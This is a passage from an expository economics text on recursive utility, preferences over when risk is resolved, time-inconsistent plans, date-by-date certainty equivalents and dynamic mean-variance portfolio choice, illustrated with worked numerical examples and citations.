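In general she prefers early resolution if α is greater than 1 − ρ and late resolution if it is smaller. In Kreps and Porteus's form, she prefers early resolution whenever G is convex and late resolution whenever it is concave. With √c = 9, the example has G = √(9 + x²), where x is the expected value of the next date's utility. This G is convex, so she prefers the early toss, which gives the average of G(0) = 3 and G(4) = 5, or 4, to the late toss, which gives G(2) = 3.61.

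Chew and Epstein proved that, given continuity, a consistent person who never cares about timing must maximise expected utility from date 2 on. Suppose that at date 2 she ranks lottery m above lottery n. By consistency, at date 1 she prefers an early toss between m and some third lottery p to the same toss between n and p. Because timing does not matter to her, she has the same preference when both tosses are late. By consistency again, at date 2 she ranks the mixture of m and p above the mixture of n and p. Mixing in a third lottery therefore never reverses her ranking, which is the independence condition from which expected utility follows. If she also looks only forward, G must be a straight line in x, which again ties her attitude to risk to her attitude to substitution. This result is part of a three-way conflict, described by Kubler and colleagues, between consistency, separation and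 indifference to timing.

### How much is early news worth?

A preference for early news can be reasonable. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, imagine a doctoral student about to leave for a month in France. His exams have been graded, and he can learn the result before he goes or when he returns. They consider either choice perfectly rational. If he is instead waiting to hear which of two equally attractive universities has offered him a job, they expect him to be less likely to care when he finds out. Under recursive utility, too, the timing of a toss makes no difference when both results are equally good.

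It is harder to say how strong the preference for early resolution should be. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) asked what share of her consumption, now and at every later date, a person would give up to learn next month everything she will ever consume. The news would not help her plan, because it concerns her consumption and not her income. With Bansal and Yaron's parameters, she would give up 24% if her risk aversion is 7.5 and 31% if it is 10.

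Most of this comes from the persistence of growth in the model. Expected growth carries over 97.9% of its deviation from one month to the next, and the shocks to it are only 4.4% as large as those to consumption itself. When the elasticity is 1 and volatility is constant, Epstein and colleagues obtain an exact formula for the premium, which in the present notation is

π = 1 − exp(−½(α − 1) · σ²β²/(1 − β²) · (1 + k²)).

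Here σ is the size of the monthly consumption shock, 0.0078, and β is 0.998. The long-run effect of a shock to expected growth relative to that of a shock to consumption is k, which is 1.91 in this model. For α = 10, the premium is 27%. Without the persistent part, k is 0 and the premium falls to 6.6%. Models of rare economic disasters show the same pattern, with a premium of 18% in one where disaster risk is constant and 42% in another where it drifts slowly.

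Suppose the same average consumption would be worth 100 without risk. With risk aversion of 10 and changing volatility, the risky stream is worth 43 if the uncertainty resolves gradually and about 62 if it all resolves next month. Waiting for news therefore accounts for 19 of the 57 points lost to risk. Epstein and colleagues give a larger share, between two-thirds and three-quarters, but they divide the gain from early news, expressed as a ratio, by the gain from removing all risk. That measure would be well above zero even if timing did not matter.

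They find such premia implausible on the basis of introspection, which they admit is subjective. Changing the parameters does not easily solve the problem. An elasticity close to 1/α would make the premium small, but Bansal and Yaron found that in their model an elasticity below 1 makes the safe interest rate too high or too volatile. Disappointment aversion gives extra weight to outcomes below the certainty equivalent. Using it in place of the expected utility inside M does not help either, because premia roughly double if the two rules value one month's risk equally.

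One defense, suggested by Kreps and Porteus, is that the model may leave out some planning that early news would improve, so that utility from consumption also reflects the value of that planning. This is reasonable, but nobody has described such planning that is worth a quarter of lifetime consumption. Another defense is Epstein's. He regards the timing premium as a drawback of separating risk aversion from substitution, and one can accept that drawback without believing that people care much about timing. The size of the premium still matters on this view, because it measures how serious the drawback is.

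A more obvious defence, that waiting makes people anxious, does not fit the model. If anxiety grows with the length of the wait, the compensation a person wants for bearing a given risk must change as the date of the result approaches. She would then revise her plans, which recursive utility rules out.

### An experiment with YouTube

Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, measured the premium directly. Their 61 subjects in Berlin divided two 90-minute laboratory sessions, each made up of 180 half-minute units, between watching YouTube and a dull task of moving sliders on a screen. Money would have been a poor reward, because people who know their income early can plan better. The subjects made their choices at an initial meeting, one week before the first session and five weeks before the second.

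In the early option, a subject received 100 units of YouTube in the first working session and immediately tossed a coin to decide between 170 and 10 units in the second. In the late option, the subject tossed the coin at the start of the second session, and the sure amount in the first varied from 30 to 170 units. A subject who needed 110 units to accept the late toss was giving up 10 units out of an expected 190, or 5.3%, to learn the result early.

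The average premium was 4.5%. It was below 2% for 59% of subjects, whom Meissner and Pfeiffer count as roughly indifferent, and above 10% for another 15%. Two subjects would have given up more than a third of their YouTube time, and nobody strongly preferred the late toss. The published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), reports an average of around 5%. Kubler and colleagues say that roughly 40% of its subjects were indifferent to timing.

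The 5% figure and the 31% from the asset-pricing model are not directly comparable because they concern very different risks. With α = 10, an elasticity of 1.5 and no discounting, the Epstein–Zin–Weil formula gives a premium of 4.2% for this task, because the person would accept the late toss in return for 108 units instead of 100. The average result is thus compatible with the parameters that Epstein and colleagues criticise.

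The large number of indifferent subjects is harder to explain, as is the failure of recursive utility to predict individual subjects' premia. Meissner and Pfeiffer used other choices to estimate each subject's risk aversion, discounting and willingness to substitute, and then calculated the premium that recursive utility predicts for that subject. The predicted and measured premia had no significant correlation in the draft and a negative correlation in the published version. Some people do seem to care about the timing of news, but the formula does not predict which ones.

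### Choosing what is worse in every case

Recursive utility can also lead a person to choose a plan that turns out worse however the coin lands. The following two plans illustrate this for the earlier person with ρ = ½ and α = ¾. In both plans, the coin is tossed just before date 3.

| | Date 2 | Date 3, heads | Date 3, tails | Total, heads | Total, tails | Value from date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
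| Plan A | 9 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 13.0 |
| Plan B | 4 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 24 | 14.5 |

If she knew the result of the toss, she would prefer Plan A by one unit, whatever the result. Since she does not know it, she prefers Plan B. Moving utility from date 2 to date 3 protects her against ending up with nothing at date 3, and she is willing to give up one unit for this protection whichever way the coin falls.

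In *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (2017), Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand asked which recursive preferences avoid such choices, a property they call monotonicity. They found that the monotone preferences include two known families but exclude several of the models that Epstein, Zin and Weil proposed. An earlier working paper, *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion* (2014), reports that these two families are the only Kreps–Porteus preferences that are both stationary and monotone.

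In the first family, named after Uzawa and Epstein, the value of a plan is u(c) + b(c)E[Vₜ₊₁], where the discount factor b may depend on present consumption c. The formula takes a plain average of the plan's next-period values across outcomes, so a plan that is better under every outcome has the higher average.

The second family, which Hansen and Sargent introduced in 1995, uses the exponential certainty equivalent with the same γ at every date:

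Vₜ = u(cₜ) + βCE(Vₜ₊₁).

Suppose one plan gives u now and then xᵢ under result i, another gives u′ and then xᵢ′, and the first is better under every result. Then xᵢ is greater than xᵢ′ + (u′ − u)/β for every i. Adding a constant to every outcome raises an exponential certainty equivalent by that constant, so CE(x) is greater than CE(x′) + (u′ − u)/β, and the first plan is also better before the toss. With the power function in M, adding a constant to every outcome does not generally raise the certainty equivalent by that constant, which is why Plan B can be preferred before the toss. An elasticity of exactly 1 is an exception, because the logarithm of V then follows the exponential formula.

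The second formula also removes the inconsistency that discounting caused for exponential utility of a total reward. The person in that example chose between a sure 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 3 at the next date. She planned to gamble but then took the sure amount. With the same γ and β, a person with recursive utility knows she will value the gamble at 0.64 at the next date, and halves that to get 0.32 today. The sure amount is worth 0.45 today, so she plans to take it and later does. She still cares when she learns the gamble's result. If she could learn it today, the gamble would be worth 0.49 to her instead of 0.32.

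Monotonicity also affects predictions about saving. Bommier and Le Grand (2019) prove in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings* that when future income is uncertain and interest rates are known, a more risk-averse person with monotone recursive preferences always saves more.

### Caring about every later date

The value of the continuation enters a recursive formula only through the next date. That restriction may look arbitrary. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, consider someone who has won a trip to Hawaii in two weeks' time. Next week she will be happier because of the trip, and today she may look forward to that happiness. They see no reason why she should not also care directly about how well off she will be in Hawaii. Her well-being would then be

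U₁ = V(c₁, U₂, U₃, …),

where each later U is her overall well-being at that date, including her concern for the dates after it. Galperti and Strulovici prove that, if she uses the same rule at every date, she is time-consistent only if V depends on c₁ and U₂ alone.

If U₃ did matter directly, she could face two continuations with the same U₂, one with more consumption at date 2 and the other with a higher U₃. She would be indifferent between them at date 2 but not at date 1, because their U₃ differs. A slight improvement to the one she ranks lower at date 1 would make her prefer it at date 2 while still ranking it lower at date 1, so the two rankings would conflict.

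Over three dates, let

U₃ = u₃, U₂ = u₂ + ½U₃, U₁ = u₁ + ½U₂ + ¼U₃.

Writing U₂ and U₃ in terms of the utilities at each date gives U₁ = u₁ + ½u₂ + ½u₃. At date 1, the person gives dates 2 and 3 equal weight, but at date 2 she gives date 3 only half the weight of date 2. The earlier person with 24 units to divide had the same weights, so she revises her plan in the same way. Her present bias comes from caring about all her future well-being. At date 1 she values utility at date 3 both directly and through its effect on her well-being at date 2, but her choices at date 2 take account only of the second.

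With the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on for later well-being, she gives every later date's utility a weight of ½ in the present. More generally, Galperti and Strulovici show that weights on well-being of the form γaᵗ, where t is the number of dates ahead, produce quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a common model of present bias in which a person applies one extra discount factor to everything that isn't immediate. They interpret γ as how vividly she imagines her future well-being, and a higher γ makes her less biased toward the present.

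The direct term arguably counts the same pleasure twice, because well-being at date 2 already includes everything she cares about at date 3. Without that term, her utility is recursive and she is consistent. This objection is weaker when the later dates belong to different people. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) studies that case. A grandmother may care about her grandchild for the grandchild's own sake as well as for her daughter's. With the weights above, she wants her daughter to give the grandchild's consumption the same weight as the daughter's own, but the daughter gives it half as much.

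## Certainty equivalents taken date by date

Recursive utility takes the certainty equivalent of a whole continuation, and this is what makes the timing of news matter. Larry Selden and Ivan Stux had proposed a different order of calculation in an unpublished 1978 paper, *Consumption Trees, OCE Utility and the Consumption/Savings Decision*. Their consumer first replaces the risky consumption of each date by its certainty equivalent. She then adds up discounted utilities as if those amounts were sure. Over three dates,

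U₁ = u(c₁) + βu(m₂) + β²u(m₃), where mₜ = v⁻¹(E[v(cₜ)]).

The function v describes her attitude to risk at a single date, and u describes her willingness to shift consumption between dates. At a later node she applies the same formula to the remaining dates, using probabilities conditional on reaching that node.

### Two functions, chosen freely

The rule extends one that Selden (1978) gave in *A New Representation of Preferences over "Certain x Uncertain" Consumption Pairs* for two dates, with risk only at the second. Selden wanted economists to be able to specify attitudes to risk and to time separately, which expected utility does not allow.

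*Time Preferences, Conditional Risk Preferences, and Two-Period Cardinal Utility* (Rossman and Selden, 1978) gives an example of the trouble this can cause. A consumer maximises expected utility over two dates. Her elasticity of substitution is ⅓ and, if she consumes 10,000 at date 1, her relative risk aversion toward gambles at date 2 is 2. Neither value is unusual, but together they determine her risk aversion at other levels of date-1 consumption. If she consumes 11,000 at date 1, her relative risk aversion around a date-2 consumption of 22,400 is −4.76, which makes her strongly risk-seeking. Under Selden's rule, her relative risk aversion can be 2 whatever she consumes at date 1.

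The rule is also easy to calculate. It depends only on the probabilities of different consumption levels at each date, not on how consumption is related across dates or when the person learns the outcome. If she consumes 9 at date 2 and a coin toss decides whether she consumes 0 or 16 at date 3, then date 3 is worth a certain 4 when v is the square root function. With u(c) = c and no discounting, the two dates are together worth 13 whether the toss comes early or late.

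However, because this rule ignores the connection between dates, it ranks the two earlier lotteries equal. One gives 1 at both dates or 4 at both, the other gives 1 then 4 or 4 then 1, and each date's certainty equivalent is 2.25 in both lotteries. The Danish subjects who demanded better odds before accepting positively correlated payments were not, on average, indifferent in this way.

### The state that did not happen

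With only two dates and certain consumption at the first, the rule agrees with recursive utility and causes no inconsistency. With three or more dates, plans can change. Suppose v(c) = √c, u(c) = c and there is no discounting. Just before date 2, the state turns out to be good or bad with equal probability. In the good state, the person consumes 25 at date 2 and 1 at date 3. In the bad state, she can choose either 4 at both dates or 1 at date 2 and 9 at date 3.

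| Choice in the bad state | Certainty equivalent for date 2 | Certainty equivalent for date 3 | Value at date 1 | Value once the bad state occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 4 | 12.25 | 2.25 | 14.5 | 8 |
| 1, then 9 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 10 |

At date 1 she plans to take 4 and 4. If the bad state occurs, no risk remains, so she compares the options by their totals and takes 1 and 9 instead, because 10 is more than 8.

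Her consumption at date 1 has nothing to do with the reversal. It adds the same amount to both plans, so the table leaves it out. The cause is the good state. With a square root, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of g or b is

(½√g + ½√b)² = ¼g + ¼b + ½√(gb).

The last term ties consumption in the bad state to consumption in the good state at the same date. It equals 2.5√b at date 2, where g is 25, and 0.5√b at date 3, where g is 1. Moving from (4, 4) to (1, 9) lowers √b by 1 at date 2 and raises it by 1 at date 3, so this term changes by −2.5 + 0.5 = −2. The larger total of (1, 9) adds back only 0.5. Once the bad state has occurred, this term drops out and only the total matters.

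If the good state instead gave 1 and then 25, the plan with (4, 4) would still be worth 14.5, but the plan with (1, 9) would be worth 17. She would then want (1, 9) from the start. Her date-1 ranking of two continuations in one state therefore depends on what she would have consumed in the other, which violates history independence. In the 9-unit example, the violation came from utility already received.

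She could keep to her plan by continuing to count the good state at date 2. Its contribution to the average of √c is 2.5 at date 2 and 0.5 at date 3, so she would value (4, 4) at (2.5 + 1)² + (0.5 + 1)² = 14.5, as before. This is state augmentation again, but she now needs a separate number for every remaining date instead of a single running total, as well as the original probability of the state she is in. If she looks only forward at date 2 but foresees the choice she will make then, she would give up as much as 1.5 units of date-1 consumption to commit to (4, 4).

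Recursive utility with the same attitudes (ρ = 1 and α = ½) produces no reversal. It first adds up consumption within each state, giving 26 in the good state and 8 or 10 in the bad one, and then takes a certainty equivalent across states. The plan with (4, 4) is worth 15.7 and the plan with (1, 9) is worth 17.1, so she prefers (1, 9) at both dates.

Even if she can commit to the date-by-date plan, choosing it violates a principle that Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, call ordinal dominance. Roughly, a plan that gives at least as good a stream in every state should rank at least as high. Both plans give the same stream in the good state, and in the bad state (1, 9) is the better stream by her own riskless ranking, yet at date 1 she rejects the plan that gives it.

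They prove that dominance conflicts with consistency for a person who applies one ranking afresh at each date. If she satisfies both, adds up discounted utilities when there is no risk, and does not change her ranking when all consumption is scaled up or down, then under some continuity conditions she must maximise expected discounted utility. Epstein–Zin utility keeps consistency and gives up dominance. Chew and Epstein explore keeping dominance and giving up consistency, and treat their consumer as sophisticated. The date-by-date rule violates both conditions, which makes it harder to defend as a model of rational choice than either alternative.

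### Three properties in conflict

Under this rule, time and risk preferences remain separate, and a person is indifferent to when risk is resolved. Kubler and colleagues point out that standard models cannot combine these two properties with time consistency for every plan a person might face.

The coin that gives 0 or 16 at date 3 shows why. Suppose the person ignores past consumption, adds up consumption across dates when there is no risk, and values a gamble at a single date by the average square root of its payoffs. She consumes 9 at date 2 however the coin lands.

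1. If the toss is late, then at date 2 the gamble is as good as a sure 4 at date 3. With the 9, her continuation is as good as consuming 13 at date 2 and nothing afterward. A consistent person accepts that exchange at date 1 too.
2. If the toss is early, then at date 2 she has either 9 and 0 or 9 and 16. These are as good as consuming 9 or 25 at date 2 and nothing afterward. A consistent person is therefore indifferent at date 1 between her plan and an even chance of 9 or 25 at date 2, which is as good as a sure 16.

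So if she is consistent, she must prefer the early toss, by 16 to 13. A person who maximised average consumption would value both tosses at 17, but then her attitudes to risk and time would match. The date-by-date rule gives 13 for both because the exchange in the second step fails under it. Under this rule, she is not indifferent at date 1 between 9 followed by 16 and 25 followed by nothing, although she will be at date 2.

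| Rule | Time-consistent | Separates risk from time | Indifferent to timing | Looks only forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted utility | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epstein–Zin utility | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Certainty equivalents date by date | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Curve on lifetime utility, past remembered | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is a solution for anyone willing to let past utility affect present choices. Kubler and colleagues would also qualify the second row. They do not regard the two attitudes as fully independent, because a person with Epstein–Zin utility who prefers early news must have α above 1 − ρ. Raising α makes her more averse to risk and also changes how much she wants early news, so an economist who sees her behaviour change cannot tell which is responsible.

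### When asset returns remove the conflict

Kubler and colleagues ask whether the three properties ever conflict in a particular problem common in finance and macroeconomics, instead of trying to reconcile them for every possible plan. A consumer starts with some wealth and decides at each date how much to consume and how to divide her savings among assets that pay off one period later. Both u and v are power functions, with any elasticity of substitution and any relative risk aversion.

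Kubler and colleagues prove that her choices are time-consistent if and only if her certainty equivalent return is the same at every node of a given date. This is the sure return she considers as good as the risky return on her best portfolio. Suppose her relative risk aversion is ½ and her only asset turns each unit saved into 0.81 or 1.69 with equal probability. The average return is 1.25, but the certainty equivalent return is (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 1.3)² = 1.21.

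The certainty equivalent of the return may change from one date to the next, and the risks behind it may differ between nodes. For this consumer, a node where the only asset pays a sure 1.21 is equivalent to one with the risky asset. A more risk-averse consumer would not find them equivalent, so whether the condition holds depends on the consumer's risk aversion as well as on the market. The condition always holds when returns are drawn independently from the same distribution at every date.

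A three-date problem shows why the condition works. With power functions, a consumer at date 2 spends a fraction of her wealth that depends on the certainty equivalent return but not on the amount of her wealth. If that return is the same at every node, so is the fraction, and the certainty equivalent of her date-3 consumption is the same multiple, a, of her date-2 consumption at every node. The certainty equivalents taken at date 1 therefore satisfy m₃ = a·m₂. The good and bad states differ only in scale, so what she would have consumed in one has no bearing on how she should divide consumption between dates in the other.

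The same effect arises if we change the earlier example so that the good state offers the bad state's two options at 6.25 times the size. She can then have 25 at both dates, or 6.25 followed by 56.25.

| Good state | Bad state | Value at date 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25, then 25 | 4, then 4 | 24.5 |
| 25, then 25 | 1, then 9 | 25.0 |
| 6.25, then 56.25 | 4, then 4 | 27.6 |
| 6.25, then 56.25 | 1, then 9 | 30.6 |

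She plans to take the rising option in both states, and she will still want it whichever state occurs. In the original example, consumption in the good state had to fall from 25 to 1, which made date 2 seem much more important when she planned than it would once she was in the bad state.

Under the same condition, she makes the choices that maximize Epstein–Zin utility. In the last row of the table, the stream in each state is worth ten times its date-2 consumption. Recursive utility adds across dates first, getting 62.5 and 10, and then takes the certainty equivalent, 30.625. The date-by-date rule takes the certainty equivalents first, getting 3.0625 and 27.5625, and their sum is also 30.625. The order of the two steps makes no difference when consumption is divided across dates in the same proportions in every state.

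The consumer's problem also becomes much simpler, because she can choose her portfolio using v alone and then decide how much to save as if the certainty equivalent return were a sure rate of interest. More risk lowers that return, and she responds as she would to a lower interest rate, saving more if her elasticity of substitution is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

The online appendix by Kubler and colleagues extends the theorem to consumers who need a minimum amount at every date, provided a safe asset is available. It also covers the case where u and v are both exponential. An investor with these utilities puts the same amount into risky assets however much she saves, so any extra saving goes into the safe asset. Her choices are consistent as long as the future safe rates are known in advance, even if the distribution of risky returns changes from node to node.

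The agreement with Epstein–Zin utility makes the two models hard to distinguish. If consumption growth is independent over time, an economy of date-by-date consumers has the same asset prices as an economy of Epstein–Zin consumers with the same parameters. Data on saving, portfolios and prices from such an economy could not be used to tell which type of consumer it contains. But with an elasticity of 1.5 and risk aversion of 10, the Epstein–Zin consumer would give up about 9.5% of her consumption to have all risk resolved early, while the date-by-date consumer would give up nothing.

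But offering the consumer early news would break the condition, because if she learned at date 2 what her asset would pay at date 3, she would face a sure return of 0.81 at one node and 1.69 at another. The three properties coexist because the plans over which they conflict are never available to her in this market.

### What the inconsistency costs

Real returns probably do not meet the condition exactly. Kubler and colleagues therefore calculate how much a sophisticated consumer loses because she cannot commit to her original plan. They use her date-1 ranking to compare that plan with the one she follows without commitment, and express the difference as a percentage of consumption.

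Their main calibration uses a two-state process that Melino and Yang constructed in 2003 to match the historical mean and variability of both share returns and the safe interest rate. The safe asset earns about 6.4% a year in one state and loses about 4.8% in the other. The state changes each year with probability 0.57. The consumer plans for 60 years with a discount factor of 0.96.

With risk aversion of 10, the loss is at most about 1% if her elasticity of substitution is between 0.5 and 0.75. The paper's introduction gives a loss of about 4% for an elasticity of 1.5, but its discussion of the simulations gives about 7% for the values used in long-run-risk models. Bansal and Yaron's long-run-risk model has an elasticity of 1.5 and risk aversion of 10, so the two figures appear to describe the same case, and the paper does not explain why they differ.

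It makes sense that the loss grows with the elasticity, because a person who moves consumption easily between dates reacts more strongly when her ranking changes. The person who switched from (4, 4) to (1, 9) is an extreme case, since her elasticity is infinite with u(c) = c. Switching lowers the value of dates 2 and 3 by about 10%.

How serious the inconsistency is therefore depends on an elasticity that economists disagree about. Kubler and colleagues favour estimates by Crump and co-authors, who used consumers' own expectations and put it between 0.5 and 0.8, with 0.5 as the best estimate. At those values the loss is small. Long-run-risk models need a higher elasticity, so the date-by-date rule is least consistent in the models where its indifference to timing would be most useful, since the amount of consumption people would give up for early news looks implausibly large there.

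Further simulations vary the safe rate directly over 30 dates, for a consumer with an elasticity of 0.5, risk aversion of 5 and no discounting. In one case where the rate varies between −10% and 10%, she loses less than half a percent. If it varies between −30% and 30%, the loss can reach about 8%. Longer horizons raise the loss at first, but it differs little between 60 and 90 dates.

The calibration has only two states, which Kubler and colleagues themselves call "overly simplistic". The economy is also slightly more likely to switch states than to stay in the same one, whereas the largest premia for early news arise when growth stays high or low for years. The 4% loss therefore cannot be fairly compared with the 31% that an Epstein–Zin consumer would give up in Bansal and Yaron's model, because the two consumers do not face the same economy.

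Kubler and colleagues leave open whether an economy of sophisticated date-by-date consumers would produce a much smaller equity premium than one of Epstein–Zin consumers. The simulations take asset returns as given, so an answer would require, among other things, a model in which prices respond to consumers' behaviour. Earlier empirical work does not settle the question. Hall and Zin applied the Selden–Stux rule to data in the 1980s, but Chew and Epstein note that the equations used in that work fit only a naive consumer, who never notices that she keeps abandoning her plans.

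## Mean-variance and tail-risk objectives

Under the date-by-date rule, plans changed because of a state that did not happen. The same problem arises when a person cares about a single final total but evaluates the whole distribution of its possible values instead of averaging a utility over them. Harry Markowitz proposed the best-known criterion of this kind in 1952, in which an investor weighs her portfolio's expected value against its variance, the average squared distance from the expected value. Markowitz's investor chooses once and waits for the result. An investor who can trade along the way, and reapplies the criterion each time she trades, may abandon her original plan.

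### Variance within and between branches

Let the score of a final total X be

E[X] − θVar(X), with θ = 0.1.

A person tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she receives 10. If it lands tails, she chooses between 4.2 for sure and a second fair toss that yields 2 or 8.

| Choice after tails | Expected total | Variance of total | Value at the start | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 for sure | 7.1 | 8.41 | 6.26 | 4.2 |
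| Even chance of 2 or 8 | 7.5 | 10.75 | 6.43 | 4.1 |

She plans to gamble, and after tails she takes the sure amount. The law of total variance explains why:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | first toss)] + Var(E[X | first toss]).

The first term is the average variance within the two branches, and the second is the variance between their expected values. The gamble has a variance of 9, and she reaches it half the time, so it adds 4.5 to the first term. But it also raises the expected value after tails from 4.2 to 5, closer to the 10 she gets after heads, which lowers the second term from 8.41 to 6.25. The total variance therefore rises by only 2.34, which lowers her objective by 0.23, while the increase in the expected total raises it by 0.4. Once the coin has landed tails, the gamble no longer reduces the variance between branches. Its own variance then lowers her objective by 0.9, while its higher expected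 value raises it by only 0.8.

If heads paid less than 5.85, she would plan to take the sure amount from the start. Her ranking after tails thus depends on what she would have received after heads, which violates history independence. Money she has already received makes no difference, because adding the same amount to every outcome does not change the variance. Under the square-root curve, by contrast, her ranking depended on past utility but not on the branches not taken.

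### A target fixed in advance

Finding the best initial plan was long a hard problem. *A Geometric Approach to Multiperiod Mean Variance Optimization* notes that researchers in 1971 reported "enormous difficulties" with it. Li and Ng (2000), in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, derived an exact formula by embedding the problem in a family of ordinary problems, at least one of which has the same solution.

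The embedding works because the variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number η, and the best η is the expected value itself. So

E[X] − θVar(X) = max over η of E[X − θ(X − η)²].

For a fixed η, the right-hand side is an ordinary expected utility of the final total, so dynamic programming can maximise it. The person repeats this for different values of η and keeps the best result, where η equals the plan's expected total. At that η, expanding the square gives E[τX − θX²] plus a constant, with τ = 1 + 2θE[X*], where X* is the total under the best plan. *The mean-variance portfolio selection based on the average and current profitability* (2024) states the result in this form and credits it to Zhou and Li (2000), who studied continuous trading. Cong and Oosterlee (2016) describe the new problem as linear-quadratic, a standard type in control theory.

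In the tree, the right η is 7.5. After tails, the sure amount then scores 4.2 − 0.1(3.3)² = 3.11 and the gamble scores 3.48, so the equation gives the original plan, which is to gamble. With η = 7.1, the expected total with the sure amount, the investor still gambles, so 7.1 is not the expected value of the plan it produces. An investor who starts afresh after tails replaces 7.5 with the expected value of what remains, 4.2 for the sure amount or 5 for the gamble, and therefore switches to the sure amount.

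With η fixed at 7.5, she wants the total to be as close as possible to 12.5, so she prefers 12.5 to any larger total. Mean-variance scores have this fault in general. For example, an even chance of 0 or 22 scores 11 − 12.1 = −1.1, less than getting nothing for sure. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, use the smallest change to the formula that rules out such choices, and they characterise the best portfolios when returns are independent over time. This change does not remove the reversal here, because it alters a score only if some outcome exceeds the expected value by more than 1/(2θ), which is 5, and no outcome in the tree does.

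### Three investors in one market

The tree has only one decision. With continual trading, the three ways of choosing lead to quite different portfolios, which Vigna (2021), in *Tail optimality and preferences consistency for intertemporal optimization problems*, sets side by side. Suppose that a safe asset earns nothing and that a stock has an expected return of μ a year with standard deviation σ. Let δ = μ/σ. The investor starts with wealth w₀, has wealth w at date t, and cares about her wealth at date T. The amount she holds in the stock is

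- precommitted (Li and Ng, Zhou and Li): (δ/σ) · (w₀ − w + e^(δ²T)/(2θ))
- continually re-solved (Pedersen and Peskir): (δ/σ) · e^(δ²(T−t))/(2θ)
- equilibrium (Basak and Chabakauri): (δ/σ) · 1/(2θ).

(If the safe asset earns interest at rate r, w₀ grows at that rate and the last term in each formula shrinks by the factor e^(−r(T−t)).)

Let μ be 7%, σ 20%, T ten years, w₀ 100 and θ 0.05.

| Policy | Stock at the start | Stock after five years | Expected final wealth | Standard deviation | Value at the start |
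|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 59.6 | 24.6 if wealth is 120, 94.6 if it is 80 | 124.0 | 15.5 | 112.0 |
| Continually re-solved | 59.6 | 32.3 | 124.0 | 23.0 | 97.6 |
| Equilibrium | 17.5 | 17.5 | 112.3 | 11.1 | 106.1 |

The precommitted investor aims for a wealth of 134. She sells stock as her wealth approaches this target and buys more after losses, borrowing if necessary. This strategy keeps most outcomes close together just below the target but creates a small chance of very heavy losses.

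The second investor is naive, so her formula is the first one with w in place of w₀ and the time left in place of T. Holding 59.6 in stock at the start makes sense if she will later sell after gains. But she replans from her new wealth at every moment and never makes those sales. Her expected wealth is the same as the precommitted investor's, with far more variance. By her initial ranking, she does worse than if she had never bought stock, which would have been worth 100. She may answer that she no longer ranks anything from the starting date, and that she did what seemed best at every moment.

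Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*, solved the problem for a sophisticated investor. (They called her portfolios "dynamically optimal", a phrase that Pedersen and Peskir later used for the re-solved ones.) Let mₜ be the final wealth she expects at date t, given what her later selves will do, and Jₜ her score at that date. The law of total variance gives

Jₜ = E[Jₜ₊₁] − θVar(mₜ₊₁).

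She has to track J and also m, which is the auxiliary function of the extended Bellman system in this problem. Suppose her later selves will hold a fixed amount of stock regardless of their wealth. Then one more unit of wealth tomorrow raises both J and m by one unit, so today she only has to weigh the gain and the variance over the next period. Holding an amount h for one period contributes hμ − θh²σ², which is largest at h = μ/(2θσ²). This amount, 17.5 in the example, doesn't depend on her wealth either, so the supposition holds.

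Vigna distinguishes between following a plan that is optimal as a whole from the current date and taking an action that begins the optimal plan from that date. The precommitted investor does both, but only at the start. The re-solving investor always does the second but never the first. The equilibrium investor does neither under the mean-variance criterion, but she does maximise exponential utility with risk aversion 2θ. A fixed holding makes her final wealth normally distributed, and for a normal distribution the exponential certainty equivalent is exactly the mean minus θ times the variance.

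Björk and Murgoci showed that such a substitute exists for a large class of inconsistent objectives. They concluded that inconsistent preferences add nothing to the behaviour economists can explain. Vigna sees a drawback in the same result, since the investor becomes consistent by acting on preferences that are not hers. Which reading seems right depends on the reader's approach. An economist who observes only the portfolio cannot tell this investor from one who actually holds the substitute preferences, but an investor who cares about variance has reason to mind the change.

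Wang and Forsyth found in 2011 that restrictions on trading can improve the combinations of mean and variance available to a sophisticated investor, who follows the equilibrium policy. In the tree, removing the sure 4.2 would raise her value at the start from 6.26 to 6.43, because her later self could no longer abandon the original plan by choosing it.

No policy avoids all three of these defects. Vigna proves that if an objective adds a convex function of expected final wealth to an expected utility, a plan can remain best at every date only if that function is linear. The mean-variance score, E[X − θX²] + θ(E[X])², has this form, but its last term is curved. The theorem assumes a stock with some excess return; otherwise holding none is best at every date. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. In the tree, the person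 expects 7.5 at the start and will expect either 10 or 5 after the first toss. The square of 7.5 is 56.25, and the average of 100 and 25 is 62.5. The difference, 6.25, is the variance between branches, which the later selves leave out.

Which defect matters least depends on how the policy is used. Vigna cites work by van Staden, Dang and Forsyth that compares the three policies at the same expected wealth. The precommitted policy has the lowest variance and the highest median, but the worst extreme losses. For outcomes below the expected value, the equilibrium policy beats the re-solved one. In a second paper, they studied the effect of using the wrong market model. Such errors harm the precommitted policy's results more than the equilibrium policy's when trading is unconstrained, but less when it is constrained.

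### The average of the worst outcomes

Variance penalises good surprises as well as bad ones, whereas conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures only the worst outcomes. At level α, it is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it equals the ordinary average at 100% and approaches the worst case as α nears zero. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) note its standing in banking regulation and its use in reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from rewards. They give the example of planning a surgeon's path to an organ, where a route that is short on average may pass too close to an artery.

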